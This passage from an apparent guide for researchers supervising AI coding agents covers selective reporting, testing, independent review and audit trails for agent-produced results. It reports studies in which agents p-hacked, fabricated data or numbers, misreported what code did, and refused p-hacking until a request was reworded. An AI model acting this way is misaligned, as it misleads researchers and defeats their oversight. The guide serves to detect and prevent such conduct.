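Agents also tend not to report the correction prominently. In the employment trials, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna corrected 58%. But none of the four returned the corrected value as the p-value of its main finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in their opening. A researcher who reads the whole report and finds a sentence mentioning 300 tests should treat the main finding as an idea for the next study, whatever its reported p-value.

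### Does the prompt create the problem?

The agent was partly following instructions, since the prompt asked for a compelling finding. The four rates between 54% and 98% all come from that request, so they don't measure how often an agent reports false findings when asked a neutral question. But the prompt also encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and a busy researcher could easily write something similar without meaning to cheat.

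*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral and biased prompts. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) tested the claim that immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent. Under the neutral prompt, most estimates from both agents were compatible with no effect, and Claude Code concluded that the data supported the claim in 10% of its runs. When it was instructed to select results that supported the claim, that share rose to 90%.

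The agent's estimates hardly changed under the biased prompt. A neutral run of Claude Code produced 53 estimates on average, of which roughly ten were significantly negative and two significantly positive, so it already contained results that could support either conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, the agent used a rule to draw a conclusion from its estimates, such as requiring that four of six be negative and significant. Under the biased prompt, it mostly left out the rule rather than adopting a weaker one. Checking the individual numbers would not have revealed this. The researcher can prevent it by writing the rule into the approved plan and having a script apply it, as in the cropping project.

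Less direct pressure had less effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the views of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents' methods changed, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had found that such personas had a large effect: 12 of 17 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 17 with the opposite persona reported significant positive ones. Gunsilius and colleagues obtained similar numbers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no agent using Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result in line with its persona. Yet Luna reported significant findings in 98% of the employment trials. Newer models seem less influenced by political personas, but they still respond to a request for something worth reporting.

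Miao and colleagues also developed the agentic bootstrap, which measures how much a result depends on the prompt. It keeps the data fixed, reruns agents with contrasting personas, and measures how extreme the reported result is among all the analyses the agents considered. The m-value is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. For the immigration finding with the multiplier of 2.42, the m-value was 0.23, so the finding was unremarkable among 811 analyses. An m-value can show that an analysis is unusual, but it can't show whether an ordinary one is significant only because the agent selected it. It also depends on which personas the researcher includes.

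Real users also put pressure on agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. In a number of sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days. One user asked the agent to look for valid reasons for removing a date. According to the same paper, Asher and colleagues showed in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026) that rewording a request in this way can get past an agent's refusal to p-hack. An agent that refuses to manipulate results on request therefore offers little protection when a researcher has convinced herself that the day was unusual.

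### Choosing a safeguard

Four safeguards deal with selection at different points.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the question or the test after seeing the results | Unexpected findings need new data | The agent departs from the plan |
| Sample splitting | Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it | A smaller sample for the final test | The agent sees the test half, or someone tests on it repeatedly |
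| Reporting all specifications | Hiding unfavourable analyses | Much more to read, and no single valid p-value | The list omits analyses that nobody ran or logged |
| Replay | Overstating the evidence for a selected finding | Hundreds of agent runs and some missed effects | The agent misdescribes its analysis, or a person did the selecting |

Preregistration gives the clearest guarantee if the researcher already knows her question, and freezing the design, as described earlier, makes later changes visible. But a plan doesn't stop an agent from running extra analyses. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code went beyond its own research design in every run, with an average of 2.6 times as many specifications as planned. The researcher should have a script pick out the planned result and mark everything else as exploratory.

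With sample splitting, the agent explores one part of the data freely and then tests its best finding once on the other part, which it couldn't read before. The smaller sample makes the test more likely to miss a real effect. In the employment trial with the 6.2-point effect, using half the participants would reduce the chance of detection with a test chosen in advance from 79% to about 50%. For the 9.6-point effect, the chance would fall from 99% to about 86%. The half-sample figures are close to those of the replay test, but they are upper limits because they assume that the agent has already chosen the right outcome in its half. Splitting may miss somewhat more real effects than replay, but it requires one agent run where replay required 240. It is the better first choice unless the dataset is too small to divide or the agent has already seen all of it.

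Reporting all specifications suits questions that have several reasonable answers. Readers learn more from seeing that 50 of 53 estimates point in the same direction than from seeing only the best one. The list of specifications should come from the harness's log, since the agent's own count may be incomplete.

When new data are easy to collect, as with photographs of oaks, testing a finding on them is better than any statistical correction. But nobody can repeat New Jersey's minimum wage increase, so a researcher who lets an agent explore the data from all 410 restaurants has to either replay the agent's search to correct for it or present the finding as exploratory.

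## Testing the code and reviewing the work independently

Every statistical safeguard assumes that the code does what the agent reports. Agents readily write tests for their code, but a researcher who sees forty passed tests may wrongly conclude that the code is right. A test only compares the program's output with an expected answer, so if the agent based that answer on the same misunderstanding as the code, the test will pass anyway.

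### When the test repeats the mistake

The completion checker that Lee and colleagues found in *Into the Unknown* failed in this way. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete but missed four planned runs because it checked the agent's launch script against itself instead of the plan.

Ordinary code tests can be circular too. Suppose the evaluation script in the cropping project writes accuracies as fractions, such as 0.903, but the agent's analysis script is written for percentages. The analysis script subtracts 0.889 from 0.903, gets 0.014 and reports "no useful difference", because the plan requires a difference of at least 1 percentage point. The real difference is 1.4 points. The agent's tests all pass because the test tables it made up also use percentages.

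Bridgeford and colleagues recommend writing the tests before the code, with concrete inputs and expected outputs. This helps most when the researcher supplies the expected outputs herself and keeps the tests where the agent can't edit them. They also suggest adding a test for every bug found, so that it can't return unnoticed.

### Checks with an independent answer

*Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, suggests writing a second version of a calculation with plain nested loops, which is slow but obviously correct, and comparing its output with that of the fast version. For example, suppose a score should give common and rare species equal weight, and a classifier correctly identifies all four photographs of a common species but only one of two photographs of a rare one. The score should be (100% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 75%. If the fast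 version returns 83.3%, it has ignored the weighting and divided the five correct answers by the six photographs.

The comparison catches indexing errors, wrong denominators and other mistakes introduced when code is made compact. It does not catch a misunderstanding that both versions share. If the agent writes both and takes "accuracy" to mean the plain average, both return 83.3%. The researcher should therefore write the slow version herself or read it line by line, which is feasible when it has ten lines.

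An established program can also serve as the reference. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist recalls asking Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run on his Mac's graphics processor. The agent produced a working program and said it used the processor, but quick tests showed that it did not and that it was much slower than the original. Checking only the numerical output might not have revealed either problem.

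The researcher can test the agent's code on simulated data for which she knows the correct answer. Suppose the agent's script calculates a 95% confidence interval for a classifier's accuracy. She simulates 1,000 test sets from a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% and runs the script on each. About 950 of the intervals should contain 90%. If only 800 do, the script understates the uncertainty.

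This test can't catch errors caused by something the simulation leaves out. Suppose the 2,000 real photographs show 200 trees, ten photographs each, and the classifier's errors on the same tree have a correlation of 0.3. If the simulation treats all photographs as independent, the script passes. But on the real data, the uncertainty is larger than the script reports by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 69% of the time.

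**Negative controls.** A negative control is a test in which there should be nothing to find, and it can also use the real photographs. The researcher could cover every leaf with a grey rectangle of the same size, then train and test the classifier as usual. It should do no better than always naming the most common species. If it does much better, it has learned to recognise the background, perhaps because each species grows in a different garden. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because the background also helps the classifier identify the species in that test.

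A negative control can't show whether a program misses real effects. A broken classifier that names the same species every time would pass, so the researcher also needs a positive control, like the one Shin and colleagues used.

**Analysis code should stop on unexpected input.** Agents tend to write code that handles a problem by substituting a default value and continuing. This suits a web server, as Fred Hutch notes, but in an analysis it hides errors. If the leaf training script can't find the pretrained parameters, it might start from random ones without warning. The full recipe would then score about 84% instead of 91.2%, and the ablation would wrongly suggest that pretraining makes no difference. The guide's instruction file forbids such fallbacks and requires the program to stop with a message stating what it expected.

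It also recommends having the code check facts that must hold, such as the number of records in the output. In the cropping project, a line requiring 12,000 photographs in both versions would have stopped the program when it found only 11,640. Another line could reject accuracies below 1 to catch the mix-up between fractions and percentages. These checks miss wrong values that look normal. A failed check also leaves the agent with a program that will not run, the situation in which agents in PRBench fabricated data, so the instructions must allow the agent to report failure. The researcher should look closely at any edit that removes a check.

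### Breaking the code to test the tests

Barnes points out that a passing test doesn't prove that wrong code would fail it. He recommends mutation testing, in which someone deliberately breaks a program and sees whether any test notices. The rule from the cropping project makes a small example:

```python
def verdict(without_crop, with_crop):
    diff = mean(with_crop) - mean(without_crop)
    if abs(diff) >= 1.0:
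        return "effect"
    return "no useful difference"
```

The agent's two tests from the trial run, with differences of 3 and 0 points, both pass. The researcher makes five changes, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. She then adds two tests, with differences of exactly 1 point and −3 points, and repeats the process.

| Change to the program | Original two tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
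| `>=` becomes `<` | Caught | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Caught |
| `1.0` becomes `2.0` | Missed | Caught |
| `abs` removed | Missed | Caught |
| The two means change places in the subtraction | Missed | Missed |

The original tests caught one change in five. The missing `abs` would have done the most damage, because the code would have reported "no useful difference" even if cropping had lowered accuracy by 3 points. No test can catch the last change, since the absolute difference between the means is the same in either order. Barnes calls such cases equivalent mutants, and someone has to decide whether a change the tests miss is an equivalent mutant or exposes a gap in the tests.

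Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the code, but it doesn't show whether the original program is correct. All four tests use percentages, so they would still pass if the real data contained fractions. To catch that mismatch, the researcher needs an independent result to compare with the program's output, or a check that the input is in percentages.

Programs such as mutmut and cosmic-ray make the changes automatically in Python code. Agents can help choose which changes to make, and Barnes cites an analysis in which language models produced more realistic bugs than mechanical methods. The work is slow because the tests must run again after every change, and simultaneous changes in one copy of the code interfere with each other. Using a separate, disposable copy for each change prevents this interference and keeps the broken code out of the project.

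### Asking for a review in a fresh session

Tests check only what somebody thought to test, but a reviewer may notice other problems. The easiest reviewer to get is the same model in a new session, which hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) with five planted errors in each. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error, and is high only when both shares are high.

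Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for single reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model reviewed its work a second time in the original session, the score fell to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh-session score.

The first version of the study had reported a clearer advantage. In his follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) audited the records, which an agent session had transcribed into files. In one run of self-reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that they were genuine model output, so he excluded the run. The remaining same-model records also lack raw output, so nobody can fully check the records the comparison relies on.

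### Adding a different model

The follow-up study used the same 30 pieces of work, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and added three reviewers from other companies. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly more than Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, no better than self-review.

When Song combined pairs of reviews, two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 on the 29 pieces where this comparison was possible. The gain may therefore come more from using a better reviewer than from using two different models.

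The 56.7% figure is also the highest for mixed pairs, which found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors across the available runs. Pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. An automatic program compared the findings with error descriptions in Korean, and it may have undercounted Claude's correct findings because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English.

A second reviewer also produces false alarms. Fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted defects. About 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were reports that an existing tool or feature did not exist. If a researcher lets the reviewer change the code in response, it may replace working code with older or broken code.

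Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this danger in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* by giving Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (in Codex) 116 programming problems with hidden tests. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it and submitted a final version without being able to run any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
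|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of the failures in its own programs and Claude fixed 26, so most of the benefit came from having any second look. Claude's programs got worse when GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, reviewed them. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct median calculation with one that failed. No combination did better than Claude alone.

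These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is a bad reviewer in general, because the prompt required a complete program every time, which made rewriting easy. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene. In a research project, the reviewer should list suspected errors and leave the code alone. The researcher or the first agent can then write a test for each suspected error and change the code only if the test fails.

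### Errors that both models miss

In Song's main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and neither found 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed only about 54 (150 × 94/150 × 86/150). Errors that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Song cites a larger study by Kim and colleagues (2025), which compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so a researcher who pairs the two best models shouldn't count on them to miss different errors.

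Two models are especially likely to miss omissions. Reviewers in Song's study found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions. A reviewer can spot a wrong sentence by reading the page, but needs a list of what should be there to notice a missing experiment. The four runs left unscheduled in *Into the Unknown* were an omission of this kind.

Two reviewers will also agree if they both rely on the same faulty source. If the plan names the wrong outcome measure, reviewers who compare the code with the plan will both approve the code. They can also agree because the second reviewer has read the first one's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later agents could see earlier agents' conclusions and simply confirmed them. Reviewers should therefore work separately, and the researcher should compare their findings afterwards.

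Having agents debate each other does not always help. Barnes calls the evidence for debate mixed, since some studies find that one agent with a good prompt does as well as several with a poor one. Because debate costs more, he would reserve it for the hardest problems.

### Showing the reviewer the files

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can judge whether an accuracy of 91.2% is plausible, but not whether any run produced it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared this kind of review with one that also checks the underlying work, using papers that agents had written alone. They assigned 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, to Kimi Code running K2.5, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Each agent worked on each topic three times, choosing its own question, running the experiments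 and writing the paper with only short guidelines. This produced 117 papers, 39 per agent.

Each paper then went through three evaluations:

1. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, read only the manuscript and scored it on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. All three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. They had to compare every number in the tables with the result files and check that the code implemented the method described. Their access was read-only, so that they couldn't change the evidence.
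3. Two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files and all the reviews, and concentrated on integrity.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Mean score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
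| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored between human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and those it had accepted (5.59). But this reviewer scored the two groups of human papers only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points apart. After inspecting the files, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

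A mismatch could be a number that differed from the result files, or a component or setting that the code did not contain. One paper by Kimi Code reported results that its program had generated by adding random variation to typed-in target values. Another, by Claude Code, claimed to cover 87 test programs when the files supported only 20. Codex had a low mismatch rate partly because it was cautious. It planned fewer than six experiments per paper, compared with about 13 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. This left it less to misreport, but also meant that many of its papers established less.

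The drop in scores is weaker evidence for the effect of file access than it appears, because the two kinds of review also used different reviewers and instructions. The agents differed greatly in how harshly they scored. As reviewers, Codex gave an average of 2.9 points, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access to the files, the three agents' own work would have averaged 6.2, 5.7 and 5.0, higher than the manuscript-only scores in every case.

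An average score can also hide a serious finding. The paper that claimed 87 test programs scored 5.60 on the manuscript alone and still scored 5.33, one of the better scores in the study, with reviewers who had the files. The mismatch rates are more informative because nobody could have established them from the manuscripts. But they come from human inspection, so they don't measure how many mismatches the agents would have found without help. The rates also apply to papers produced without human supervision, and all three models now have newer versions.

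### A review for the leaf project

The researcher can combine these findings in one review. She opens a fresh session with a strong model from another company and gives it read-only copies of the plan, code, logs and draft report, but not the first agent's summary or its claim that everything passed. She asks the model to list the runs in the plan before it opens the launch script, and then to find a log for each. She asks it to report problems rather than give a score, and to name the file and line for each problem so that she can check it herself.

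She can test this reviewer the way she tested her tests, by planting ten errors in a copy of the project, such as two swapped accuracies, a deleted log and a paragraph about a setting that the code never uses. Suppose the reviewer finds four. If it also catches 40% of real errors, each independently, it has a 22% chance (0.6³) of missing every error in a report that contains three.

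## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

If a reviewer suspects that the leaf table's 90.3% accuracy for the version without augmentation is wrong, she needs to know which five runs produced that figure, with which code and on which photographs. The audit trail is the set of records that lets someone outside the project find this out.

### What the trail holds and who writes it

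| Record | What a reader can learn from it | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the raw data | Whether the data have changed since the project began | A script that the researcher runs |
| Commits | Which version of the code existed at which time | Usually the agent, through the version-control program |
| Environment | The operating system, packages and their versions | The container or package manager |
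| Run logs | The settings, seeds and results of each run | The training program, which the agent may have written |
| Agent transcript | Each request, command and output | The harness |
| Supervision log | What the person changed by hand | A program that watches the files, or the researcher |

The supervision log is the least familiar of these. Barnes proposes it because researchers still edit some files themselves, and a transcript of their conversations with an agent doesn't show those edits.

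The records also need links to each other. If the agent changed the training script forty times, a log entry of "accuracy 90.3%" is of little use unless it includes the commit and the data hash.

The transcript is stronger evidence than the agent's own summary because the harness saves each training run's command and output as they pass through it. The model writes its summary later, from whatever remains in its context, and may leave out a crashed run or count a planned run as finished. This argument is based on how the software works, not on a measured difference in accuracy.

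*With Great Powers*, Paci's guide for social scientists, recommends an interaction log with one row per session. Each row gives the date, the model, and a sentence or two on what the researcher asked and what the agent did. Because the agent writes the rows, the log is a useful index to a long project but weak evidence of what happened in it. The researcher can check a few rows against the transcripts to judge how reliable the rest are.

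A transcript shows that the agent ran a script and what the script printed, but a script can print a constant that the agent typed in, so a reader also needs the code. An agent that can write to the folder with the transcripts can also change them, so the researcher should copy them to a place where the agent can't write.

References can lead to real sources without showing which claim each source supports. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, had a coding agent describe public software projects on evidence cards, with references to exact versions of the source files. Of 3,547 references, 3,306 led to a line of text, but only 230 were placed beside the claim they supported. The rest were in a list for the whole page. The researchers also checked the most important classifications against the sources. They found no contradictions among 176 classifications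 of basic features, but the sources contradicted 10 of 64 classifications of recurring design patterns, which require more interpretation.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on misattribution. It used the papers and working files that *Into the Unknown* had released, and labelled by hand 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions.

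| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were likely to be traceable. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%.

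Some of these numbers clearly belonged to a related result. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files gave this value for the baseline. (Fidelity measures how closely a quantum state or operation matches its target.) Another paper reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an average error. Other papers reported the result of a single run as the mean of several runs.

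Other matches look like coincidences. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only match was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds. Such coincidences are common in files with thousands of numbers. When the researchers shifted reported values by seven units in the last digit, 88% of the altered values still occurred somewhere. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and some of the 47 may be inventions. Nor is a number without a match necessarily invented. A few of the "not found" numbers came from earlier literature, and others may be correct calculations that the agent never saved.

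The study therefore doesn't establish exactly how many unsupported numbers began as real results. It does show that searching for the value alone is a poor test of whether a number is supported, because that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two team members independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 93.8%, after one of them had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so a few numbers in the "traceable" group may not belong there.

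### How the checker decides

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no AI model and always gives the same answer for the same files. The program first collects the reported numbers with their context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column heading and caption in a table. It then lists the numbers in the result files with their labels. It ignores the agent's prose, notes and code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. The check itself has four steps:

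1. **Match the value.** The program finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. An entry of 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
2. **Score the context.** It counts the words that the paper's context and the entry's label have in common. The score is this count divided by √(*a* × *c*), where *a* is the number of different words in the two together and *c* is the number in the paper's context.
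3. **Compare with decoys.** It replaces the reported value with ten neighbouring ones, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749, and scores each in the same way. If a wrong value scores just as well, the original match may be due to chance.
4. **Give a verdict.** The number is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It is "untraced" if the value occurs in no result file, apart from large blocks of raw data, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

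One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain of particles. Two entries matched this value, and the better match, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, scored 0.38, more than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a program that compresses its input. This value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the program left the number unattributed. Human labelers marked the first number "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

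The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. Without decoys, the program was just as precise on the hand-labelled numbers, but it certified 18.9% of the values that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, compared with 1.3% with decoys. The decoys therefore matter most if an agent invents numbers.

The program can still certify a misattributed number when the right and wrong results have similar labels. Suppose the leaf table reports a validation accuracy, 90.3%, as the test accuracy without augmentation. The table's context contains the words "augmentation", "test", "mean" and "accuracy". The entry's label differs only in having "validation" instead of "test". They share three of five distinct words, so the score is 3 ÷ √(5 × 4), or about 0.67. Unless a decoy scores as high, the program certifies the number. It doesn't check whether a value further away, here 88.5%,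 fits the description better.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The labelled set contains 211 numbers, excluding settings and extraction errors. The checker certified 85 of them, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In papers the researchers set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

In exchange for this precision, the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. In a paper with 100 numbers, it would leave 77 uncertified. By the estimate from the papers set aside, 57% of those, or about 44, would be traceable. A researcher who rejected all 77 would discard about 44 traceable numbers to catch about 33 unsupported ones.

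Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. For 13, the checker found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. For 6, neighbouring values in a dense table of similar results scored as well as the right one. For the other 18, a different entry, such as a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. An agent that gives its results clear, distinct labels should therefore leave fewer numbers for a person to check.

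The researchers also gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, the labelling guide, the context and the three best-matching entries, and asked it for a verdict. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust the methods. Of these numbers, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
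| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Accepted by both AI verifier and checker | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The AI verifier found far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones. Of the 211 numbers, 53 were unsupported, and the verifier accepted 19 of these while the checker accepted 7. All 19 came from the wrong source, which is the kind of error the verifier was supposed to catch. A researcher can reasonably accept a number that passes both checks and look up the others herself, starting with those that both reject.

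### Differences between agents and between judges

In the 99 submissions it could process, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers. But the checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers on average, so to reach 76% it must work better on these agents' files, perhaps because their labels are clearer. The gap therefore reflects how the agents label their results as well as how accurately they report them. The GPT-6 Astra figure also comes from only four papers.

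A second analysis tests the benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that it had passed.

| Developer of the agents | Integrity items failed, official judge | Integrity items failed, second judge |
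|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so the official ranking of OpenAI's agents above the others doesn't seem to come from favouritism alone. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could mean it favours its own developer's models, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files, which may have affected their verdicts.

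The count of 114 failed papers is therefore less certain than the ranking, because another judge might have passed considerably more. Nobody has checked which judge is closer to a human expert on the items where the two disagreed.

### Recording the evidence with the claim

The checker has to infer the source of each number from shared words because nobody recorded it when the agent wrote the sentence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose to record it from the start. Ordinary tracing software lists every model call and command, so a single number may be buried among hundreds of events. In their design, each claim has its own record, and in the leaf project the record for a wrong accuracy would arise like this:

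1. The run log and the draft paper each receive a permanent identifier and a hash.
2. A program extracts the claim "90.3% test accuracy without augmentation" from the draft and gives it an identifier too.
3. The claim's record names its evidence: the run log, the row for test accuracy and the value there, 88.5%.
4. A checking program compares the two values and adds the verdict "unsupported", with its own version number.

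If the agent corrects the draft, the system adds a new record and keeps the old one. A reviewer can then retrieve all unsupported claims in the final paper without reading the whole transcript.

Yin and colleagues also propose logging rejected candidates, human instructions and approvals, which would help to expose selective reporting. To make tampering evident, they suggest a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changed an old entry would have to recompute every later hash to hide the change, and the recomputed hashes would not match a copy of the latest hash kept outside the project.

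Nobody has tested this design on real projects. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether people reviewing papers find unsupported claims faster with such records than without them. The design also depends on the agent linking each claim to the right evidence. If the agent links the claim about test accuracy to the row for validation accuracy, the program reports that the claim is supported, because both values are 90.3%. A person checking the link would see the words "test" and "validation" side by side and could notice the mistake.

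The leaf researcher can get much of the benefit with a single results file. Each row gives the run, commit, data hash, recipe version, set of photographs, metric and value. A short script fills the table by selecting rows from this file. If the script selects validation results for a column of test results, the mistake is visible in the code as one wrong word. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting numbers from result files instead of retyping them would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they did not test this.

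### The PROOF ladder

Barnes proposes a scale, the PROOF ladder, for judging a project's records as a whole. The name stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level adds to the ones below it.

| Level | What the project must have | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, tests that cover most of the code, and results that the researcher has verified | Any access for outsiders |
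| 2. Published | Public data and a declaration of how the researcher used and controlled AI | Instructions for reproducing the results |
| 3. Reproducible | Those instructions, the software environment and file hashes, plus a successful rerun by the authors | A public record of everything the AI did |
| 4. Traceable | The raw observational data, a full change history, the prompt transcripts and a supervision log | Evidence that another agent would get the same results |
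| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with a different agent, with results inside ranges that the authors published | Confirmation by independent researchers |
| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements from independent researchers who regenerated the results with several agents | Proof that the results are true |

Level 3 doesn't protect against misattribution. If the leaf paper presents a validation accuracy as a test accuracy, anyone who reruns the code will get the same 90.3%, but the sentence reporting it will still be wrong. At Level 4, readers have the records they need to find the error, but someone still has to check the sentence against those records.

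A researcher also has to plan for Level 4 from the start, because she can't publish a transcript she didn't save. Barnes used coding agents to write vaibify, his free software for projects of this kind, and lost most of the early prompts.

Vaibify runs the agents in a container and divides a project into steps, each of which the researcher must approve. By default it checks the files every five seconds. If an agent changes a script in an approved step, vaibify warns the researcher and marks as failed the later steps that use the script's output. It finds these dependencies by scanning the code for commands that read files, and the researcher has to add any it misses.

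For Level 2, vaibify compares the local files with the public copies on GitHub and Zenodo, an archive for research data. For Level 3, it helps the researcher archive the whole container, since a newer version of the same software can change the last decimal place of a result. It also reruns the project in a copy of the container and compares the output. The current version supports projects only up to Level 3. It can store prompts, but it can't yet combine them with the other records or find gaps.

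Barnes says the ladder rates how well researchers monitored the AI, not whether their results are true. Even at Level 6, the observations may be corrupt, or different agents may have made the same mistake. His own demonstration project shows that a reproducible result can still be false. It estimates when waste heat from data centres would make the Earth uninhabitable. The answer is early 2031 if the calculation includes all of Google's published figures on AI use, and 2035 if it leaves out the earliest one. The project is at Level 3, so anyone can check the calculation byte for byte, but Barnes warns against reading the result as a forecast.

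The benefit of the ladder is also untested. Barnes describes his ideas as "proposals at best or assertions at worst" and leaves open whether reaching Level 6 with agents takes less effort than reaching Level 3 without them. He doesn't report whether projects at higher levels contain fewer errors.

### Publishing prompts and transcripts

Researchers in many fields publish a replication package with the data and code behind a paper. Paci would add the prompts and plans that the agent received, its visible reasoning and intermediate outputs, the points where a person signed off, and the model and version that produced each final file. A registry would list whether a person, an agent or both created each file, and how far a person had verified it. The registry he kept for his own guide lists an early draft by an agent as "not-verified".

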